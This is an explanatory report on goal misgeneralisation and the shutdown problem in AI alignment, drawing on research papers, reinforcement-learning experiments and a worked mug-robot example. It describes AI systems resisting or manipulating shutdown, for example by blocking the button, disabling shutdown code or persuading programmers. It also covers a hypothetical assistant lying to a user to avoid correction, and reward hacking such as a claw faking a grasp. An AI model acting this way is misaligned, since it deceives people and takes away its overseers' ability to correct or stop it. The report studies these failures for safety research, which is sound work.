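# Goal misgeneralisation and the shutdown problem in AI alignment

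## What do goal misgeneralisation and the shutdown problem mean?

Goal misgeneralisation and the shutdown problem are two topics in AI alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Goal misgeneralisation happens when designers reward a system for the right thing during training, but the system learns to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward. The system then continues to pursue that other goal competently in situations where doing so no longer achieves what the designers intended. The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an AI system that does useful work and still lets people turn it off.

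Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* as a small test case for a larger question about correcting AI systems. The term "goal misgeneralisation" came later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted it from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) in place of their own earlier phrase, "objective robustness failure".

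### Learning from reward

An office robot that collects dirty mugs and loads them into a dishwasher could be trained by reinforcement learning. Its designers let it practise in a few mock offices rather than writing instructions for every mug and desk. During this training, a program gives the robot one point for each dirty mug that ends up in the dishwasher. The rule for awarding points is called the reward function. The rewards are only numbers, which a training algorithm uses after each round of practice to adjust the robot so that whatever earned points becomes more likely next time. The result is a policy, the learned rule by which the robot chooses its actions from what its sensors register.

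The training distribution is everything the robot meets in the mock offices and how often it meets it. Suppose that in all of these offices dirty mugs are on desks and clean mugs are in cupboards, and nobody thought about this. A real office where people keep clean mugs on their desks is then out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations met in training. So is an office with a spiral staircase, if none of the mock offices had one. Designers can rarely avoid such gaps because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, in many applications they cannot feasibly collect training data that match what the system will meet later.

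### One robot, three failures

Capability misgeneralisation is incompetent behaviour in new situations. Suppose the robot arrives in an office with glass doors and keeps driving into one of them. The designers rewarded the right thing, and nothing suggests that the robot learned the wrong goal, but its skills fail in the new office.

If the robot is then sent to the office where clean mugs stand on desks, it still navigates and grips handles well, but it washes every mug in the building, including several that people have just filled. The reward was correct here too, because the robot never earned a point for a clean mug. But loading the dirty mugs and clearing the desks of mugs earned the same points in the mock offices, and the robot learned to clear desks. This is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues would call washing dirty mugs the intended objective and clearing desks the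 behavioural objective, which is the goal the robot's actions appear to pursue.

The last version changes the reward so that the program gives a point whenever any mug enters the dishwasher, dirty or clean. The robot learns to take a mug out and put it back in repeatedly, which earns a high score. It does this already in the mock office, before it has met anything new, because each repetition earns a point. This is reward misspecification, where the training reward itself scores the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a real case in which human supervisors rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the supervisors gave it high marks.

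Shah and colleagues place the difference between three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they actually write into the training process, and the one that best describes what the system ends up doing. Reward misspecification is a gap between what the designers have in mind and what they write down. Goal misgeneralisation is a gap between what they write down and what the system does. (Many authors speak of "outer" and "inner" misalignment for the same two gaps.)

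Real systems have also pursued wrong goals. In the best-known demonstration, a game-playing agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of misgeneralisation in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, usually by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and accumulated penalties, even though its inputs included those penalties. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. This is why researchers tend to worry more about wrong goals than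 about incompetence.

What would help also depends on the diagnosis. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans ahead, with one learned component that predicts where each action leads and another that scores the predicted results. Better predictions might get the mug robot past the glass door. But if the scoring component gives empty desks high scores, better predictions make the problem worse by helping the robot empty desks faster.

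Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from a faulty reward outside invented cases. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps the raters had seen mostly innocent questions, and the model had learned to give an informative answer to anything. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues left the question open. One system can also have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the causes of misalignment into wrong inputs to training and flawed processing inside the model, but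 says the two may not separate cleanly. In its example of flattery, raters rewarded answers that matched their own views, and the model came to contain a part that works out what the user would like to hear.

### Shutting down, and being worth switching on

The clearest statement of the shutdown problem comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*. The task is to design an artificial agent, a system that acts on its surroundings, which:

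1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of that button;
3. otherwise pursues goals competently.

Many existing machines meet all three. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about an off-switch and no way to interfere with one. The difficulty begins with systems that can get around the button. Soares and colleagues list some ways to do this: disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building a new agent that has no button. A robot might do one of these things simply because it can't load mugs while it is switched off.

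The system is banned from causing its shutdown button to be pressed because a system that scored shutdown too highly would have an incentive to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues observe that it might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

Competence has to be on the list because a useless agent can easily meet the other two conditions. A mug robot that stands in the corner and never moves will shut down on command and will never touch its button, but it is useless. Part of the concern is commercial. Thornley warns that if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that do not accept it.

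Corrigibility is a broader notion. It means accepting correction in general, and accepting shutdown is one part of it. Soares and colleagues give four minimum conditions. A corrigible system:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
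4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

A mug-collecting robot could meet Thornley's conditions without being corrigible. Suppose the wire behind its shutdown button comes loose. If the robot keeps collecting mugs, it has neither prevented nor caused a press of the button, but a corrigible robot would tell someone about the wire. A corrigible robot would also let its designers retrain it to leave clean mugs alone, and Thornley's conditions do not mention retraining.

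The same paper separately lists five requirements that later authors, such as Nayebi (2026), sometimes treat as the definition of corrigibility. The requirements apply to a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number that the agent tries to maximise. The function must favour shutdown when someone presses the button, give the agent no incentive to prevent the press, give it no incentive to cause the press, favour building new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise leave the agent to its normal task. Apart from the one about new agents, these requirements are very nearly the same as those in Thornley's problem.

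Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, instead restates the problem with looser conditions. Thorstad asks for agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad specifies circumstances because different situations may call for different shutdown behaviour, and replaces Thornley's button with a request because people can ask for a shutdown in other ways. Thorstad also drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions were about to lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. If the mug robot's battery starts to smoke and the robot calls for someone to press its button, it breaks Thornley's second condition as written but none of Thorstad's.

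Thorstad is most interested in extreme circumstances, in which an agent's continued action would lead to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This focus suits the paper's target, the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence because people could not switch off a malfunctioning system. It also changes what counts as evidence, because a system that ignores a shutdown notice to finish a harmless task fails Thornley's first condition but may satisfy Thorstad's, since its continued action did not threaten catastrophe. The looser version creates a problem for developers. A button that must work only in certain circumstances relies on the system to recognise them, and a faulty system may do this poorly. Dropping the ban on causing shutdown also permits more than the case of the smoking battery. A robot that smashes crockery until someone turns it off has not tried to prevent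 a shutdown request, so only the competence requirement counts against it.

### What counts as a goal

None of these definitions implies that an AI system is conscious or that it minds being switched off. Thornley allows readers to put "acts like it" in front of every "wants" and "knows". For example, MuZero acts like it knows that rooks are worth more than knights. A preference here is part of a model of how the agent chooses. If the agent strictly prefers one available action to another, it reliably does not choose the less preferred one.

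Langosco and colleagues give a test for when behaviour deserves the word "goal". Take a trajectory, written τ, which is one possible course of a system's operation. One explanation of τ is that the system was pursuing some reward function or other. Add up the probability of τ under every candidate reward function, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand, and call the total $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, for "agent". The rival explanation is that the system was running through some rule with no aim behind it. The same sum over such rules gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, for "device". A policy has undergone goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there,

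$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

A robot that takes the shortest path to one mug after another is easy to explain as pursuing mugs and hard to explain otherwise. The robot at the glass door is hard to explain as pursuing mugs and easier to explain in other ways. Langosco and colleagues did the calculations for a small grid world. In their video-game experiments, they proposed a goal that fitted the agent's behaviour and accepted that other goals might also fit.

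Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour, and say explicitly that a system can have a goal without representing it internally or desiring it. They add the requirement that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Suppose the mug robot washes clean mugs because its camera cannot register coffee stains under the new office's lights. Shah and colleagues would count this as a failure of capability, while Langosco and colleagues could count it as goal misgeneralisation.

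Ngo and colleagues also use a stronger notion, the internally represented goal. A policy has one if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They call it an open question how far present systems work like this, and the answer matters for shutdown. If "clears desks" only summarises what the robot has done so far, it gives little guidance about what the robot will do when someone reaches for the off-switch. If the robot picks actions by predicting how many desks will end up clear, the off-switch affects that prediction, as other things in the room do.

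Shah and colleagues imagine a case close to this. An AI system learns to arrange a woman's social life at a time when she always meets her friends in restaurants, and it picks up the goal of booking restaurants. Then a pandemic begins. The system has the information that she would now rather meet by video call, but it books a table anyway. When she objects, it talks her out of correcting it by telling her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that a highly advanced system with a wrong goal would go further and stop its operators from shutting it down. That leaves the question of what happens to a system's willingness to be shut down when it has learned a goal its designers did not intend.

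## How can a system trained on the right reward learn the wrong goal?

A system trained on the right reward can learn the wrong goal because different goals can earn the same reward in training. The mug robot's training algorithm used only points, and these were the same for loading dirty mugs as for clearing desks, so they did not favour either goal. A goal is training-compatible if the robot's behaviour in training would have been optimal for it. There are usually many such goals, and which one the robot learns depends on which goals training tends to produce.

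### Equal rewards for different goals

Shah and colleagues use the standard picture of machine learning to explain the problem. A neural network has many adjustable values, and training looks for settings of those values that score well on the training data. Suppose two settings score equally well on that data but lead to different behaviour on new data. The reward then does not determine which setting training reaches. The outcome depends partly on chance, because the values start out random, and partly on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a particular network and training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. For example, a network that learns shapes more readily than colours has an inductive bias towards shape.

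Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call training ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation available for training. Suppose training is ambiguous between the intended goal and an unintended one, and that in some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does very badly on the intended one. If the training method can return any system that performs optimally in training, it may return one that pursues the unintended goal outside training.

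This almost follows from the definitions, and it concerns only what may happen, since real training methods have biases that might favour the intended goal. But it shows that a flawless reward is not enough on its own. Their example is a system that learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

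Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralisation can arise:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the system to learn robust skills. Without that variety, systems tend to memorise sequences of actions and fail incompetently when something changes.
2. There is a proxy, another reward function $R'$, that correlates with the intended objective $R$ in training and comes apart from it in the new environment.

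Both conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But a system that meets both may still learn the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues expect a system to be more likely to adopt a proxy goal if the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal. Simpler features might identify the proxy, or it might bring reward more often. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for descendants and produced people who tend to care more about food and love. A learner with limited experience or computing power will often get more of the true reward if its designers train it on a proxy, so having a proxy goal doesn't by itself mean that a system was trained badly.

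### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their experiments in a modified version of Procgen, a collection of arcade-style video games in which a program generates the levels. An agent can't succeed by memorising a few levels, so one that does well has learned general skills. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally still ran to that end.

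The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so they had not ignored it completely.

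"Run to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall at the end of the level. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's actor, which chooses the moves, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end, and a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The actor kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it reached one, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could produce a wrong goal even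 if the critic had learned the correct values.

A maze experiment gave a similar result. The agent, a mouse, learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear during training. Performance improved as the region grew, but surprisingly, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, well after "go to the corner" had stopped being a perfect proxy.

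The second maze had no special location. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and was then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 cases where it could get there without crossing the red line. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted something yellow or a diagonal line, which they never had to specify during training.

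In the last game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. They had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this goal was easier to learn because agents came across keys more often than rewards. The agents learned this proxy even though it was not perfectly correlated with the reward in training.

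### Examples beyond the first games

Shah and colleagues found the same confusion of means and ends in a simpler game. An agent earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. One version trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting more apples, even though shields had never earned it a point. Another version trained on episodes of 100 steps, which were long enough for it to see levels without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one that had trained on the full 200.

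In this game the agent created the new situation itself, by destroying the monsters. The same happened to an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees and kept learning throughout. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, but once it was skilled, it cleared the trees completely in most copies of the environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree, and they could not grow back whatever it learned later.

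One example from 2022 involves Gopher, a now-old DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt told it to give the answer to a sum once it had all the values, and included ten sample conversations. In each, the computer asked the user for two unknown values before working out the sum. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was before answering 8. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

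This harmless case is useful because it used no reinforcement learning. The ten conversations took the place of the training data, and they were consistent with both rules. The other language-model case, InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, is a less clear example. One of that model's developers guessed that the human raters had probably disagreed about such answers, which would have made the reward noisy.

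Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. They propose testing more systematically by varying, one at a time, features that never changed in training and counting how many of the changes lead to a wrong goal.

### Do these agents have goals at all?

An agent that runs right and jumps over obstacles might be acting out of habit rather than pursuing a goal. Gopher might just have copied the pattern of its examples. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the known cases of goal misgeneralisation to be sparse, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. Hadshar was unsure whether the evidence was weak because goal misgeneralisation will not affect AI systems or because it will only affect systems more goal-directed than those of the time.

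The formal definition from Langosco and colleagues turns this into a calculation. It counts low reward as goal misgeneralisation when the pursuit of some reward function $R$ explains a trajectory $\tau$ better, on average, than some aimless rule $d$ does. Written out, the two sums it compares are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

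where each $\eta$ is a prior, the plausibility of a candidate before anyone has seen the behaviour. The device term is easy to obtain: run the rule and see how often it produces $\tau$. For the agent term, a popular choice makes a trajectory exponentially more likely the more reward it earns, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\propto \exp(R(\tau))$. The same quantities also rank the candidate goals, since the plausibility of $R$ after seeing $\tau$ is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

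Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid in which each candidate goal was to reach one particular square. One policy reliably walked to the square where the goal used to be. Its path was millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its calculated probability of being an agent was about 7%. So the definition distinguishes a wrong goal from a loss of skill in cases where this should be easy.

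It is much harder to use elsewhere, because someone has to list the possible goals and say how plausible each is. For a video game that list has no obvious end, and the sums quickly become too large to compute. In CoinRun the evidence for a goal therefore comes from tests such as the permeable wall. These tests ruled out one rival goal for the actor, but they did not compare the goal "move right" with a habit of moving right.

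It is also sometimes unclear whether a system has the wrong goal or lacks a capability. The agents in the key game sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they were holding. This could be an excessive desire for keys or a failure to understand the display. Shah and colleagues' test is whether a little tuning could get the system to perform the intended task. Gopher passes easily, since it could plainly add 6 and 2. Friedl and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the system's behaviour in the new situations to be optimal for some other goal. The mouse that preferred yellow gems occasionally got stuck in a corner, so it would not strictly qualify. Trained systems rarely do anything perfectly, so the stricter test will miss many of the cases people worry about.

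Better evidence comes from testing whether a system's choices in new situations are consistent with one another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve of the agents trained on one target, and the other 96 were copies of those twelve that then trained on a second target. The researchers placed every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had encountered in training. They made 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

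Nothing in training had told the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been a jumble. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like the ratings of chess players. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining quarter. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, leaving out near-ties. (This figure averages over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.)

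An agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds will therefore usually prefer crosses to diamonds. The scores predict choices that were not used to calculate them, so attributing goals to the agents is more than an after-the-fact explanation. But this does not show that the agents look ahead or represent an outcome they are trying to bring about, since a score might only measure how strongly a certain shape and colour attract the agent. Such attraction is enough for a goal in the behavioural sense used by Shah and colleagues, but the scores do not establish whether any of these agents has the internally represented goals that Ngo and colleagues describe.

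### Which goal will training produce?

If the learner's biases decide between goals, it would help to know the biases in advance. On average, Brown and Young's agents went by shape more than colour, whereas the mouse that preferred yellow gems had gone by colour. But a general rule such as "these networks prefer shapes" would have been a poor guide to any single agent. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Black was the weakest feature, presumably because the maze walls were black too.

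The order of training also mattered. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for pursuing either. When the two targets shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much the agent came to prefer the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

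Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model of learning. They describe an object by a list $\phi$ of its features and summarise what the agent values in ten numbers, $w$. The value of an object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where $S$ is a table, the same for every agent, that records how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The probability that the agent goes to the object rather than to nothing is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. Training on a target with features $\phi_g$ raises the target's value from its current level, $v_g$, to a fixed level $v^*$. If training runs to completion, the new numbers are

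$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{v^*-v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi_g.$$

Training changes $w$ only in the direction of the current target's features, and only by as much as the target's value falls short of $v^*$. In the simplest version, a change to one feature's value doesn't affect another's, all features learn equally fast, and everything starts at zero. If $v^*$ is 1.4, training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond 0.7 each. Training on a red cross afterwards gives red and cross 0.7 each and doesn't change blue or diamond, which is why the old values persist. If the first target is a red diamond instead, red already has 0.7 when training on the red cross begins. Only 0.7 is missing, and red and cross share it equally, so red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what cross would have had without the earlier training.

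The full model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has a network with 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young used it to predict, from the training sequence alone, which of two objects an agent would prefer. It was correct in 87.71% of cases when they scored the full prediction, including how often the agent reached neither object, and in 79.03% when they scored only the relative choice between the two objects. A rival model that used only the most recent target scored 71.69% on relative choice.

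These accuracies come from a model fitted to the same agents whose choices it predicted, which would normally make them suspect. But the main measure of error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when Brown and Young held back a quarter of the training sequences. A model fitted only to agents with a single target also made useful predictions about agents with two. Ignoring the order of the targets barely reduced accuracy, so order has a real effect but explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

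The experiments used one kind of maze, one network design, one training algorithm and a single training run for each agent. Brown and Young chose to study training sequences because developers of large language models also train in stages, some of them meant to shape a model's values. The experiments don't show whether early goals persist in a language model as the pursuit of blue diamonds did in these agents. But a developer who considered only the final stage of training would have missed some of the goals these agents had learned.

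### Making the goals come apart in training

The obvious remedy is to train on situations in which the intended goal and the proxy earn different rewards. In CoinRun, moving the coin in two per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and Shah and colleagues confirmed that varied training prevents it there. But designers have to know what to vary, and they can't think of moving the coin until they realise that it is always on the right. Outside a video game, too many things stay constant throughout training for anyone to vary them all. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a major war and the price of clean water as examples.

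In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigate whether a training method can look for the right situations by itself. They first explain why ordinary training doesn't. Suppose that the cheese is in the corner in 99 out of 100 training mazes, and that reaching it is worth at most one point. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most one point in every hundred mazes, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training in practice never reaches the exact optimum, and if any average within 0.01 of it is good enough for training to stop, the result can be the corner-running mouse.

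Their first theorem generalises this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's true reward by more than some amount $C$, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average reward training may stop. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy counts as a success in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If the same share is $\beta$ after deployment, that policy's average reward there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. The theorem shows that the training objective does not exclude this policy, not that training will find it.

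The alternative is to minimise the worst-case shortfall. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\ell$, let $V(\pi;\ell)$ be the reward it can expect there. Its regret is the gap between that and the best that any policy could expect:

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy that does best against an adversary that sees the policy and chooses levels to make this gap as large as possible. The corner-running mouse does terribly, because the adversary gives it only mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

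The second theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a policy close to the minimax optimum cannot misgeneralise in this way. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have zero regret in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ for any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after deployment.

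If a maze had no route to the cheese, every policy would score zero there. An adversary looking for the lowest score could always choose that maze, and the mouse would learn nothing from it. An adversary looking for the largest shortfall, or regret, would choose a different maze, because the mouse's regret is zero where no policy could have done better.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that may be hard to meet. Designers must be able to train the agent in the levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, the reward must be correct in those levels, and the adversary must find the worst levels exactly. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens only gradually.

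Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Across runs, between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels separated the intended goal from the proxy, with 0% and 100% as comparisons. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels kept producing the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

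The regret-based methods mostly did better. The simpler one stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also makes small changes to those levels. In the corner maze, every version learned the right goal when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some did so with fewer. They worked by finding these rare levels and training on them far more often than random sampling would.

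But to find them, a method needs to know how well an agent could have done in a level, and usually nobody knows. In one set of tests, a separate program calculated the best possible score, and the more advanced method was then very robust in all three worlds, even at the smallest share above zero. The realistic version estimates the best possible score using the highest score any agent has achieved in that level so far. In keys and chests, the more advanced method then did worse than ordinary training. High scores are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low there, the regret looked small, and the adversary chose other levels.

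When no training level separated the goals, the outcome depended on whether the random changes could create one that did. The changes used in the main tests could not. When the changes could move the cheese away from the corner, the more advanced method prevented the failure. This is encouraging, but it brings back part of the original problem, since somebody has to decide which changes are possible.

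A language model might help researchers notice what to vary. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 records of a mouse in the corner maze and asked how its training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 judge which of two runs was better, and used the judgements to create a new reward. They continued training in the original mazes with this reward. The mouse's performance improved for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese could appear, most of all at a medium size. The new reward made no difference when the cheese was always in exactly the same place, because it could penalise running to the corner only when the cheese was elsewhere.

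Shah and colleagues suggest leaving the ambiguity unresolved for situations that nobody thinks of and no search finds. Designers could train many networks that all fit the data and have the system ask a person whenever the networks disagree. A mug robot built this way would stop at the first clean mug on a desk, because some of its networks would output "wash" and others would not. But if the robot acts only when all its networks agree, it might stop at almost everything and be too cautious to be useful. If it follows a weighted vote instead, its behaviour depends heavily on how plausible its designers thought each goal was before training.

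## Why would a system have a reason to avoid being shut down?

A system has a reason to avoid shutdown if it has a goal that it can advance only while it is running. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, which the system pursues because it helps with something else and doesn't have to value for its own sake. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that, without special precautions, even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot will resist being turned off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarises the reasoning: if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on.

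Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, meaning goals that it pursues for their own sake, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's first example is self-preservation, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
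2. If the agent is still around then, it can often do things that make success more likely.
3. So it has a reason now to make sure that it will still be around.

None of these steps requires a bad goal. Suppose the mug robot has learned to wash dirty mugs, exactly as its designers intended. If someone turns it off at noon, the afternoon's mugs stay dirty, so it has a reason to keep running. A robot that wrongly learned to clear desks has the same reason. Giving a robot the task its designers had in mind therefore doesn't remove the problem. Thornley allows one exception, which is an agent that always does what people want, since it would also shut down whenever they wanted. But designers don't know how to build such an agent, so they want a shutdown button that works without one.

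The argument gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, but other reasons may outweigh it. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. A robot whose only goal is to have the breakfast mugs clean by ten has no reason to keep running after that. Omohundro called self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

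Bostrom also points out that software can copy itself. A software agent may have little reason to stop people from turning off one copy if others will keep pursuing the same goals. It would still have a reason to stop people from changing its goals. Bostrom considers keeping its goals in a sense more fundamental than survival, because an agent that survives with different goals will no longer work towards its current ones.

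### Prevent, Leave or Press

Thornley's first theorem makes precise how a preference for staying on leads an agent to interfere with the button. It covers a simple situation in which either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody presses it and the agent keeps running. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. (Thornley calls the last option "Cause", but this report uses Thorstad's name, "Press".) The three options differ only in how likely the agent thinks a press would be.

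Suppose the mug robot values each possible shift by the number of mugs it washes. A shift that someone cuts short is worth 5 and a full shift is worth 50. If the robot leaves the button alone, there is a 90% chance that someone will press it. Blocking the button lowers the chance to 10%, but takes as long as washing one mug. Leaving the button alone is then worth

$$0.9\times 5+0.1\times 50=9.5,$$

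and preventing a press is worth

$$0.1\times 5+0.9\times 50-1=44.5.$$

The robot blocks the button. It does so without any dislike of being off, simply because 50 mugs are more than 5.

Suppose its designers notice this and try to make shutdown attractive by adding a bonus of 55 to any shift that someone cuts short, which makes the short shift worth 60. The robot no longer blocks the button, but it does better by pressing the button itself, because that guarantees the short shift.

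| Option | Chance of shutdown | Value if a short shift is worth 5 | Value if a short shift is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 90% | 9.5 | 59 |
| Prevent, at a cost of 1 | 10% | 44.5 | 50 |
| Press, at no cost | 100% | 5 | 60 |

To see why these are the only two results when interference is free, write $P$ for the value of the shift if someone presses the button, $U$ for its value if nobody does, and $q$ for the chance of a press. An option is then worth

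$$qP+(1-q)U=U-q\,(U-P).$$

The robot does best with the lowest $q$ it can get if $U$ is larger than $P$, and with the highest if $P$ is larger. $q$ makes no difference only when the two are equal, so the designers would have had to set their bonus at exactly 45.

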